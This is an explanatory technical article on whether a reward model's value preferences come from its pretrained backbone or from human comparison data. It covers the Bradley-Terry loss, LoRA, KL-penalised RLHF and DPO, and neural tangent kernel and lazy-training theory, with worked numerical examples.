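# How much of a reward model's values comes from its starting weights and how much from feedback

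## What a reward model starts from and what training changes

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots and other language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

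Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a very large body of text and retraining it on a much smaller set of human comparisons between responses. Its scores can therefore reflect the comparisons, the original language model, or both.

Reward models trained on the same preference data can still favor different answers when they are built on different base models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten publicly released reward models score every token (a word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that they were also trained on the same preference data.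 The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

"Values" here means something measurable, either a consistent pattern in the kinds of responses that score high or a stance that a language model expresses when asked. Score patterns do not settle whether a network holds values in any deeper sense.

### From language model to reward model

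The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The recipe starts with GPT-3, a model pretrained to predict the next token in text from the internet. The lower layers of such a model turn text into long lists of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns those features into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

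OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a common form of instruction tuning. To make the reward model, the team removed the last layer, which predicts tokens, and trained the rest of the model to output a single number. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs of responses per prompt.

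The inherited part of the network is the backbone and the new final layer is the head. In the common design the head is linear:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h(x, y) is the list of features the backbone computes from both, and w and b are the head's weights. If the backbone computes 4,096 features, the head has 4,097 weights, while the backbone has billions. Training can fit the comparisons by changing w, which changes how much each existing feature affects the score. It can also change the backbone, which changes the features themselves.

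The head usually starts from random numbers, so the first scores are an arbitrary mixture of inherited features. According to *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a random head can distort the features beneath it early in training. Yang, Ding and colleagues therefore kept the old token-predicting layer next to the new head and trained both, so that the features remained good for writing text. The "Love" and "Freedom" models were trained this way. Christian and colleagues note that this method may preserve the base model's influence more strongly than ordinary training does, so the two models are weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

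### Seeds and checkpoints

A reward model's "starting point" can refer to several stages of training. The earliest is the random seed used in pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. The next stage is the pretrained checkpoint, the weights at the end of pretraining. After that comes the instruction-tuned checkpoint. OpenAI's reward model started from one, and so did the training runs by Christian and colleagues, which used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

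An experiment that varies one aspect of the starting point gives little information about the others. Models that differ only in random seed share an architecture, a corpus and a developer, whereas Gemma and Llama differ in all three. The developer of an instruction-tuned checkpoint may already have trained it on human feedback, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, so a value that a reward model inherits from it could come from earlier labelers rather than from internet text. Unless qualified, "starting point" means the weights immediately before the reward model's preference training, whichever checkpoint supplied them.

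### The Bradley-Terry loss

Comparisons enter training through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It treats the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as a function of the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeler chose, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

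The Llama-based model in the opening case scored "freedom" at 3.359 and "love" at 2.281. The difference is 1.078, and σ(1.078) is about 0.75, so the model in effect predicts that three people in four would choose "freedom". The loss on that comparison would be 0.29 if a labeler chose "freedom" and 1.37 if the labeler chose "love".

The pressure on the score difference equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice, so it is about 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Comparisons that the model already predicts well barely change it. Feedback changes the model most where labelers disagree with its current scores, and does little to correct a leaning that the comparisons never contradict.

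### What comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change it. Eisenstein and colleagues call the model "underdetermined" because if r(x, y) fits the data, so does r(x, y) + C(x) for any function C of the prompt. Developers set the offset by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' example answers averaged zero, and Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

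Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable. In the study of ten models by Christian and colleagues, the average token score on the "greatest thing" question was −30.4 for one Gemma-based model and 16.6 for one Llama-based model, but that gap does not show what either model favors. Researchers can instead compare how each model ranks responses to the same prompt.

A second gap in the data, which is harder to close, is that the comparisons don't link all the responses. *Recent advances in the Bradley-Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, states that comparisons determine a set of scores up to one common shift when they link all the items into a single connected network. If the items fall into separate groups, each group's scores can shift independently. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so every prompt forms at least one separate group, which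 is the source of the free constant C(x). If nobody compared a response with anything, the comparisons alone don't constrain its score.

A reward model uses the same backbone and head to score every response, including those unlike any in its training data. The features that helped predict the labelers' choices therefore also determine the scores of unfamiliar responses. Two backbones can fit the same comparisons equally well through different features but produce different scores for an unfamiliar response. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this pattern in reward models that had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data.

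The strength of a preference is also hard to recover. Each comparison records which response won, and *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, notes that large RLHF datasets typically contain each comparison only once. A slight preference and an overwhelming one can therefore be recorded the same way.

One-word answers are probably rare in datasets made up mostly of full replies. If so, the comparisons constrain the scores for "Love" and "Freedom" less than the scores for full replies. The two models do disagree, but this is weak evidence that leanings inherited from the starting weights survive on questions that labelers judged directly and often.

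### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, every weight in the backbone is free to change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each chosen weight matrix W₀ and add a trainable correction:

W = W₀ + s · BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The width of B is the rank of the correction. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model. Christian and colleagues used rank 32 in their own training runs. At that rank, the correction to a square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% of the matrix's roughly 16.8 million.

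Low rank limits the number of independent directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it moves in those directions or how large the effect is. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets and in reinforcement learning, but fell behind when the dataset exceeded the low-rank correction's capacity. The experiments did not include reward models.

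LoRA and full fine-tuning can perform equally well but change a model's weights differently. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2-7B in which capturing 90% of the variance in a full fine-tuning update required 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA update. In a reinforcement learning comparison in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. Strong inheritance found in LoRA-trained reward models may therefore not carry over to fully fine-tuned ones, which need to be tested separately.

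### From scores to behavior: the KL penalty and DPO

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalize it for drifting away from where it began. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and let π₀(y|x) be the probability under the original model. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], summed over all responses y

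This is the average, over responses that the trained model produces, of the log ratio between the new probability and the old one. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution:

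π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the original model produces "love" three times as often as "freedom", and the reward model scores "freedom" 1.078 higher. With β = 1, the odds of "freedom" over "love" rise by a factor of e^1.078, about 2.9, which makes the two words almost equally likely. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 8.6, and when the model produces one of the two words, it is "freedom" about 74% of the time.

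A starting model can thus influence the final chatbot in two ways, as π₀ and through the backbone of the reward model. Christian and colleagues make this point against earlier work that had traced bias only to the KL penalty.

Solving the same formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. Rafailov and colleagues used this in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The quantity β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] is DPO's implicit reward.

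If training begins with π equal to π₀, as is usual, the implicit reward starts at zero for every response and measures only the change since then. The starting model still matters because its probabilities are a factor in the final ones and its features affect how an update on one response changes the probabilities of others.

### Three meanings of "anchored"

The claim that a reward model stays anchored to its starting point could mean that its weights change little, or that its features or expressed values stay the same. Researchers measure the change in weights as the distance between the two sets of weights. They can study the change in features by comparing what the starting model and the reward model compute for the same text, or through the neural tangent kernel, which describes how an update made for one input changes the output for another. Comparing expressed values requires a measure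 that applies before and after training, such as how a language model's probabilities and a reward model's scores rank the same words.

A toy network with two features and four weights shows that what a reward model starts from can differ from what training changes. The first feature equals 1 for the answer "freedom" if its weight exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. The second works the same way for "love". Both weights are 1.01, so each feature equals 1 for its answer. The head multiplies the first feature by 0.51 and the second by 0.49, so "freedom" scores 0.51 and "love" scores 0.49.

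| Change during training | Weights stay close? | Features stay the same? | "Freedom" still ranks first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head weights go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Head weights grow a hundredfold, to 51 and 49 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of the "love" feature falls from 1.01 to 0.99 | Yes | No | Yes |

The first and third changes each move the weights by less than 2% of their overall size. Together, the rows show that the weights can stay close to their starting values while the features or the ranking change, the features can stay fixed while the weights or the ranking change, and the ranking can stay the same while the weights or the features change substantially.

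The reversal in the first row depends on a near tie, and real reward models contain near ties. The Llama-based model that ranked "freedom" first, with a score of 3.359, gave "LOVE", in capitals, a score of 3.250. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference implies a 53% chance that a person would choose "freedom" over "LOVE".

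## Theory: training that leaves the pretrained features fixed

Freezing a reward model's backbone and training only the head guarantees that the model keeps its inherited features. The features can also stay nearly fixed when every weight is trained, if training fits the comparisons with weight changes so small that the network's output changes almost linearly with them. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In this regime, a short formula gives the score of any response, including responses that no labeler saw, and shows how the base model and the labels each affect the score.

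### The linear approximation and its kernel

Let θ be the full list of a reward model's weights, θ₀ their starting values, and z a prompt together with a response. The gradient ∇r(z; θ) has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the score of z changes as that weight changes. For small changes in the weights, the score follows its first-order expansion:

r(z; θ) ≈ r(z; θ₀) + ∇r(z; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

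The right-hand side is linear in the weights but not in the text, because the gradient can be a complicated nonlinear function of the prompt and response. It has the same form as a linear head on fixed features, except that the features are the entries of ∇r(z; θ₀), one for every weight in the network, instead of the few thousand numbers that the backbone passes to the head. Training changes the coefficient on each feature but not the features themselves.

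Suppose that training takes one gradient descent step on an example z′. The step changes the weights by c · ∇r(z′; θ₀), where the number c depends on the loss and the learning rate. Putting this change into the expansion shows that the score of z changes by c · K(z, z′), where

K(z, z′) = ∇r(z; θ₀) · ∇r(z′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel measures how a training update on one input, z′, changes the model's score for another input, z. It is large and positive when the same weight changes raise both scores, zero when an update for z′ does not change the score of z, and negative when raising one score lowers the other.

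The kernel consists of products of gradients, so it stays fixed as long as the gradients keep their starting values. Conversely, if the kernel stays the same for all pairs of inputs, the gradient features are fixed for practical purposes, because they can change only by a rotation, which doesn't affect what a linear model can learn from them.

### Why the kernel might stay fixed

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, for fully connected networks that start from random weights, it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. As the layers widen, each neuron's activity changes less during training, but there are more neurons, and their combined change still affects the output. The lower layers of a lazy network do learn, but each part of them changes too little to alter the gradients.

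Reward models have layers of finite width and start from pretrained weights, so this theorem does not apply to them directly. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) argued that lazy training comes from the scale of the output and does not require infinite width. Multiplying a network's output by a large number α means that a weight change of about 1/α can produce a given change in the output. The error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the weight change, which makes it about 1/α² before the multiplication. After the multiplication it is about 1/α, so it shrinks as α grows.

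A model with a single weight w shows the effect. Its output is α(w + w²), w starts at 0, and the target is 1. With α = 1, training has to move w to 0.618, and the slope of the output rises from 1 to 2.24, so the linear approximation fails. With α = 100, training only has to move w to 0.0099. The slope rises by 2%, from 100 to about 102, so the model remains almost linear throughout.

For squared-error loss, Chizat and colleagues give a criterion. Training is lazy when the following quantity is far below 1:

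κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²

The first factor is the distance between the starting outputs and the targets. D²f measures the curvature of the output with respect to the weights, and Df measures its slope. In the one-weight model, κ equals 2/α, which is 2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The criterion also gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to be lazy without rescaling, because the first factor is small when a network's outputs are already close to the targets.

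The theory gives weaker guarantees for the Bradley-Terry loss than for squared error. For general losses, the theorem assumes that the model's output starts at zero, and it covers only a fixed length of training. When a model can fit every comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score differences grow, so no finite weights minimize it. A long enough run can therefore leave the linear regime even if training was lazy at first.

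### The kernel form of a reward model

For comparison number i, let z_i⁺ be the prompt with the chosen response, z_i⁻ the prompt with the rejected response, and p_i the probability that the model currently gives to the labeler's choice. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, −log p_i, is

−(1 − p_i) · [∇r(z_i⁺) − ∇r(z_i⁻)]

A gradient descent step with learning rate η moves the weights in the opposite direction. By the linear approximation, the score of any response z then changes by

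η(1 − p_i) · [K(z, z_i⁺) − K(z, z_i⁻)]

Adding up all the steps gives the trained model:

r(z) ≈ r₀(z) + Σ a_i [K(z, z_i⁺) − K(z, z_i⁻)], summed over all comparisons i

Here r₀(z) is the starting score, and a_i is η times the sum of 1 − p_i over the steps that used comparison i. The result follows from substituting the Bradley-Terry loss into the update rule for a general loss in Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Training raises a new response's score if the response resembles the chosen responses more than the rejected ones, and the starting weights determine how resemblance is measured.

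The labels determine which response in each pair gets the plus sign, and the base model supplies K. Both affect a_i, since the model's current scores determine how much each comparison still changes them. Apart from the starting score, the formula multiplies the two influences together, so it gives no general way to split a score into a percentage from the base model and a percentage from the feedback.

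The effect of a comparison on a new response's score depends only on how much more the new response resembles one of the compared responses than the other. Similarities that all three share, such as being in English or concerning the same subject, have no effect.

The formula also implies that if all starting scores are zero, reversing every label reverses the sign of every learned score. A fixed kernel therefore has no preference of its own for "love" or "freedom", but its associations determine which word benefits when labelers reward something else. If a real reward model ranked "love" above "freedom" under both the original and the reversed labels, the explanation would have to lie outside the formula, such as nonzero starting scores or a kernel that changed during training.

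### One comparison and two base models

An invented example shows how the same label can have opposite effects. A labeler reads the prompt "What should I do with my life?" and prefers "Follow your heart" to "Save your money". Two reward models, one built on base model A and the other on base model B, train on this one comparison. Base model A associates following one's heart with romance, and base model B associates it with independence. The table gives each model's kernel values for two answers to the question about the greatest thing ever.

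| Kernel similarity | Base model A | Base model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Love" and "Follow your heart" | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "Love" and "Save your money" | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "Freedom" and "Follow your heart" | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| "Freedom" and "Save your money" | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In both models, each training response has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the other training response. All scores start at zero, and the learning rate is 1.

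At the first step each model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 0.5, so the comparison has weight 0.5. In model A, "love" gains 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 and "freedom" changes by 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.1. In model B, "freedom" gains 0.3 and "love" changes by −0.1. After the second step, "love" leads by 0.62 in model A and "freedom" leads by 0.62 in model B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each model therefore predicts that 65% of people would choose its leading word over the other.

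The two models still agree on the training comparison. Both give the labeler's choice a probability of 82%, so accuracy on that comparison could not distinguish them.

Direct feedback can remove the disagreement quickly. Suppose a labeler now picks "love" over "freedom", and that in both models each word has similarity 1 to itself and 0.34 to the other. Model B gave this choice a probability of 35%, so the new comparison starts with a weight of 0.65. One step changes the difference between the words' scores by 0.65 × (1 + 1 − 0.34 − 0.34), or about 0.86, which puts "love" ahead by 0.24. Feedback can therefore overturn an inherited association even with a fixed kernel, but someone has to collect a comparison that bears on it.

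### What a new head leaves in place

A reward model begins preference training with a new head, so it no longer has the base model's old outputs. For the linear head r(z) = w · h(z) + b, the derivative of the score with respect to a head weight is simply the corresponding feature. The kernel becomes

K(z, z′) = h(z) · h(z′) + 1 + B(z, z′)

The first term measures how similar the backbone's features are for the two inputs. The 1 comes from the constant b and cancels when the formula subtracts the rejected response from the chosen one. B(z, z′) collects the contributions of the backbone's weights, all of which pass through the head's weights w. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) makes the same split for models that predict tokens, separating a part that depends only on feature similarity from a part that involves the output layer.

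If the head starts at zero, every starting score is zero, and so is B. At that point the reward model inherits only the similarity structure of the features. The base model's tendency to write "love" more often than "freedom" has no direct effect on the scores. It may still affect them indirectly, because the old output layer computed its token probabilities from the same features, and a new head can recover that information if it helps predict the comparisons.

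A random head makes the starting scores and B partly arbitrary, so two reward models built from the same base model can differ in them. Small starting values for w keep these differences small.

With a frozen backbone, the kernel formula is exact for gradient descent, and it simplifies to a statement about the head:

w = w₀ + Σ a_i [h(z_i⁺) − h(z_i⁻)]

Each comparison adds to the head a multiple of the difference between two lists of features. Tomihari measured the average cosine similarity between the features of different samples, where 1 means the same direction, and found 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. This suggests that the features share a large common component, which mostly cancels in the subtraction, so the reward model learns from the remainder.

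When the backbone is also trained, the new head can make the lazy account inaccurate. B grows with the square of the head's weights, so the kernel changes as the head trains, even if the backbone hardly moves. The approximation holds only while B stays small compared with the feature similarities or close to its starting value.

Malladi and colleagues point out that their theorem does not cover a model with a randomly initialized head. The theorem assumes that a sufficiently wide pretrained network already solves the new task almost perfectly, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output starts close to zero. A reward model whose scores all start near zero instead gives each labeler's choice a probability of about 0.5, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the difference in scores starts at about half its maximum size.

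### Evidence from networks trained from scratch

Much of the published criticism of kernel accounts concerns networks that start from random weights. Chizat and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A wide VGG-11 image network reached 89.7% accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when forced into the lazy regime. For a wide ResNet, another image network, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. Classifiers built on random features, which do not learn features, had reached 84.2%. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain why neural networks succeed at difficult tasks.

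In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a wide trained network makes the same predictions as its kernel. They generated artificial data from a neural tangent kernel and trained networks with 10,000 neurons per layer for thousands of passes through the data. The networks had an average error of about 0.2, and most of the kernel predictors had about 0.06. Adding a second layer reduced the networks' error by about 7%, while the matching kernels barely changed or became slightly worse. The kernels had an advantage because a kernel had generated the data, and finite width or incomplete training may explain part of the gap. Even so, networks this wide and trained this long did not show the equivalence that the theory describes in the limit.

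In their review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) similarly write that networks in practice "often operate far from this limit" and that their kernels adapt to the task during training. They add that this adaptation helps most when the starting kernel suits the task poorly.

That condition limits how far these results apply to reward models. The gradient features of a random network contain nothing learned from photographs or language, so a network that cannot change them is at a severe disadvantage. Pretraining has already shaped the features of a language model. The failure of lazy training from random weights is good evidence that pretraining is not lazy, but whether fine-tuning is lazy has to be tested separately.

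### Early tests on language-model classifiers

Malladi and colleagues ran such tests in 2022 on RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words. They turned 14 classification tasks into missing-word problems, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. To classify a film review, for instance, the model had to complete "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible".

A run counted as lazy only if the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel stayed within a set distance of its starting value. Eight of the 14 tasks met both criteria consistently. On one film-review task with 64 examples per class, ordinary fine-tuning reached 89.7% accuracy and the kernel reached 89.2%. But on a task that sorts questions by type, with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 80.3% and the kernel only 56.0%.

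Malladi and colleagues chose lenient thresholds by hand, and a run could pass with almost half of its improvement unexplained. In the comparison most relevant to reward models, they replaced the missing-word format with a new classification head. The gap between fine-tuning and the kernel then grew to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been only 3. They had first trained the head on frozen features, which should have made lazy behavior more likely than starting with a random head would.

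The same paper shows that if full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent is lazy, LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel with high probability. The two methods would then generalize from feedback to new responses in nearly the same way. The structural differences that Shuttleworth and colleagues found between them would matter more for inherited values in runs that are not lazy.

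The choice of optimizer also changes the formula. Developers commonly train language models with Adam, which rescales the update to each weight. Malladi and colleagues approximate its early steps by keeping only the sign of each entry in the gradient. For a step on one comparison, the score of z then changes by

η ∇r(z) · sign[∇r(z⁺) − ∇r(z⁻)]

This expression no longer splits into one similarity to the chosen response and another to the rejected one. The factor 1 − p is also gone, so a comparison the model already predicts well moves the weights as much as one it predicts poorly, at least when each step uses a single comparison. If the gradients stay fixed, the starting weights still determine how the label spreads, but through a different kernel. The approximation holds only early in training.

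### Holding the weights near their starting values

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to produce laziness on purpose. They added a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The penalty grows with the squared distance from the pretrained weights, and λ sets its strength. Ordinary fine-tuning corresponds to λ = 0. For squared-error loss and gradient descent, they proved that the distance after training time t satisfies

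‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LE · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

L limits how fast the outputs can change as the weights change, and E is the size of the pretrained model's error on the new task. The last factor becomes t without a penalty, so the bound grows for as long as training continues, whereas a penalty keeps that factor from exceeding 1/λ.

Their bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation behaves differently. It is proportional to

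t − (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

With λ = 1, the factor in the distance bound is about 1 at t = 10 and stays there. The factor in the linearization bound is about 9 at t = 10 and about 99 at t = 100. The theorem's guarantee therefore gets weaker as training continues, even when the weights stay close to their starting values, though the actual gap may not grow.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, using LoRA with rank 8. The two tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table shows the distance from the starting weights, the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models, and accuracy at six penalty strengths.

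| Penalty λ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.519 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.589 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.615 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.520 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 0.404 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.369 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.336 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.292 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

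On CoLA, the distance fell from 0.96 to 0.28 as the penalty rose to 50. Accuracy was nearly flat up to a penalty of 10, so the model could evidently learn the task about as well while moving its weights much less. A penalty of 50 lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

A shorter distance from the starting weights did not reliably mean more linear behavior. On SST-2, a penalty of 0.1 reduced the distance by 37% but increased the gap from linearity by 22%. The gap fell below its unpenalized value only at penalties of 5 and above. On CoLA, the gap also rose and fell across penalties, though the changes were small and came from a single snapshot of training.

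The theorems assume squared error and gradient descent, but the experiments used cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a variant of Adam. Both tasks were also simple classification problems for a small model. The experiments show that a penalty strong enough to keep fine-tuning closer to its linear approximation need not reduce accuracy much. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary, unpenalized preference training of a large model is lazy.

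### A direct measurement in Llama-3-8B

Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, tested a lazy approximation on a larger model, Llama-3-8B. Their theory relied on this approximation to analyze a method that saves memory during fine-tuning by sending training updates through only some token positions. They fine-tuned the model on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

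On BoolQ, the average weight change in every group of layers was below 1.1% of the weights' original size. Kowsher and Chen treat this as indirect evidence, since a small change in the weights can still rotate the kernel. They therefore compared the kernel before and after training. For a fixed set of texts they computed a table of similarities between the model's internal features, K₀ before training and K₁ after it, and measured the alignment of the two tables:

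Alignment = ⟨K₀, K₁⟩ / (‖K₀‖ · ‖K₁‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, so an alignment of 1 means that the tables differ at most by an overall scale factor. Across four layers and five token positions, alignment was between 0.95 and 0.99 on BoolQ and between 0.92 and 0.97 on ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Challenge, nearly all the change came in the first pass through the data, and three more passes changed the values by only 0.0015 on average. These runs sent updates through 100 token positions.

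This is better evidence than weight distance alone, and the model is a size that developers use for reward models. Kowsher and Chen say it does not establish exact laziness, and they use their theory to guide design choices, not as an exact description of training. They trained the model to answer questions, not to score responses, so the measurement does not cover the disruption that a new head may cause. The similarities they tracked correspond to the h(z) · h(z′) part of a reward model's kernel and leave out B.

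Alignment can also stay high when similarities change in ways that matter for preferences. Suppose a new response starts with similarity 0.92 to the chosen response in a training pair and 0.88 to the rejected one, and training swaps the two values. If each response has similarity 1 to itself and the chosen and rejected responses have similarity 0.90 to each other, the alignment between the old and new similarity tables is 0.9996. But the difference that enters the Bradley-Terry formula has gone from +0.04 to −0.04, so training on the same label would now lower the new response's score instead of raising it.

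The example is artificial, but it assumes a large similarity shared by all the responses, which is consistent with measurements in language models. Tomihari found high average similarity between features, and Kowsher and Chen found that only a few directions, between about 1.5 and 5.2 by their measure, accounted for most of the kernel's strength. Directions that dominate the table also dominate the alignment score, even if they cancel when a reward model compares two responses. A test suited to reward models would measure how much K(z, z⁺) − K(z, z⁻) changes during preference training.

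## Theory: training that reshapes the pretrained features

If preference training changes the similarities between responses, the kernel formula no longer gives a reward model's scores. Knowing whether training was lazy or rich, however, isn't enough to tell whether the model's values were inherited from pretraining or learned from feedback. A network simple enough to solve exactly can train lazily without depending on what it learned in pretraining, and its pretraining can still influence which new features it learns in rich training.

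### What a network gains by changing its features

In the rich regime, training changes a network's internal features to fit the task. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) compared rich and lazy training on judging whether two inputs are the same. They trained two-layer networks from random weights with a logistic loss and used one scaling factor to control how much the features changed. They trained the networks on a limited set of random patterns and tested them on new ones.

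In the rich networks, hidden neurons that raised the "same" score learned to weight both inputs alike. Neurons that lowered it learned to weight the inputs with opposite signs, so two identical inputs canceled out. This solution works for any pattern, and the rich networks learned it from few examples, regardless of input length. The lazy networks kept their random features. According to Tong and Pehlevan's theory, the number of patterns lazy networks need can grow with the square of the input length.

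These networks had no pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show whether learning new features removes the influence of inherited ones. Studying that requires a theory that includes both pretraining and fine-tuning.

### A network with two training stages

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyzed both stages in a diagonal linear network. The network multiplies each number in its input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Each coefficient comes from weights in two layers:

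β = v⁺w⁺ − v⁻w⁻

The w's are first-layer weights and the v's are second-layer weights. The first layer roughly corresponds to a reward model's backbone and the second to its head. A positive and a negative pathway let the coefficient start at zero and move in either direction. Each input position counts as one feature.

The output is linear in the input but not in the weights. The gradient for v is proportional to w, and the gradient for w is proportional to v, so small weights change slowly at first and faster as they grow. Features with large first-layer weights are therefore easier to use, and training can change which features have them.

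The network first learns a pretraining task until its error is zero. Anguita and colleagues then reset the second layer and balance the two pathways, which returns every output to zero, and train the network on a second task. Three numbers describe how they set the weights:

- The absolute scale, c, is w² + v² for each feature before pretraining.
- The relative scale, λ, is (w² − v²)/c. It runs from −1, when all the weight is in the second layer, to 1, when it is all in the first.
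- The readout scale, γ, is the size of the second-layer weights at the start of fine-tuning. Its counterpart in a reward model is the initial size of the new head.

### The implicit penalty

When a task has fewer examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit the examples perfectly. Anguita and colleagues proved which set the network reaches when it minimizes squared error by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It is the set with the smallest total penalty, where a fine-tuned coefficient z adds

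q(z) = (√k / 4) · [1 − √(1 + ζ²) + ζ · arcsinh(ζ)], with ζ = 2z / √k

Each feature has its own k, which depends on b, the coefficient that pretraining gave it:

√k = 2c(1 + λ) · (1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ²

The penalty is implicit, because it comes from the weights at which fine-tuning starts rather than from a term added to the loss. A pretrained coefficient with a larger absolute value makes k larger and the penalty smaller.

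Suppose the absolute scale is 0.01 and the other two scales are 0. For a feature that pretraining used at strength 1, √k is 0.02 × (1 + 100.005), or 2.02, and the penalty on a fine-tuned coefficient of 1 is about 0.23. For a feature that pretraining did not use, √k is 0.04, and the penalty on the same coefficient is about 1.81, nearly eight times as large.

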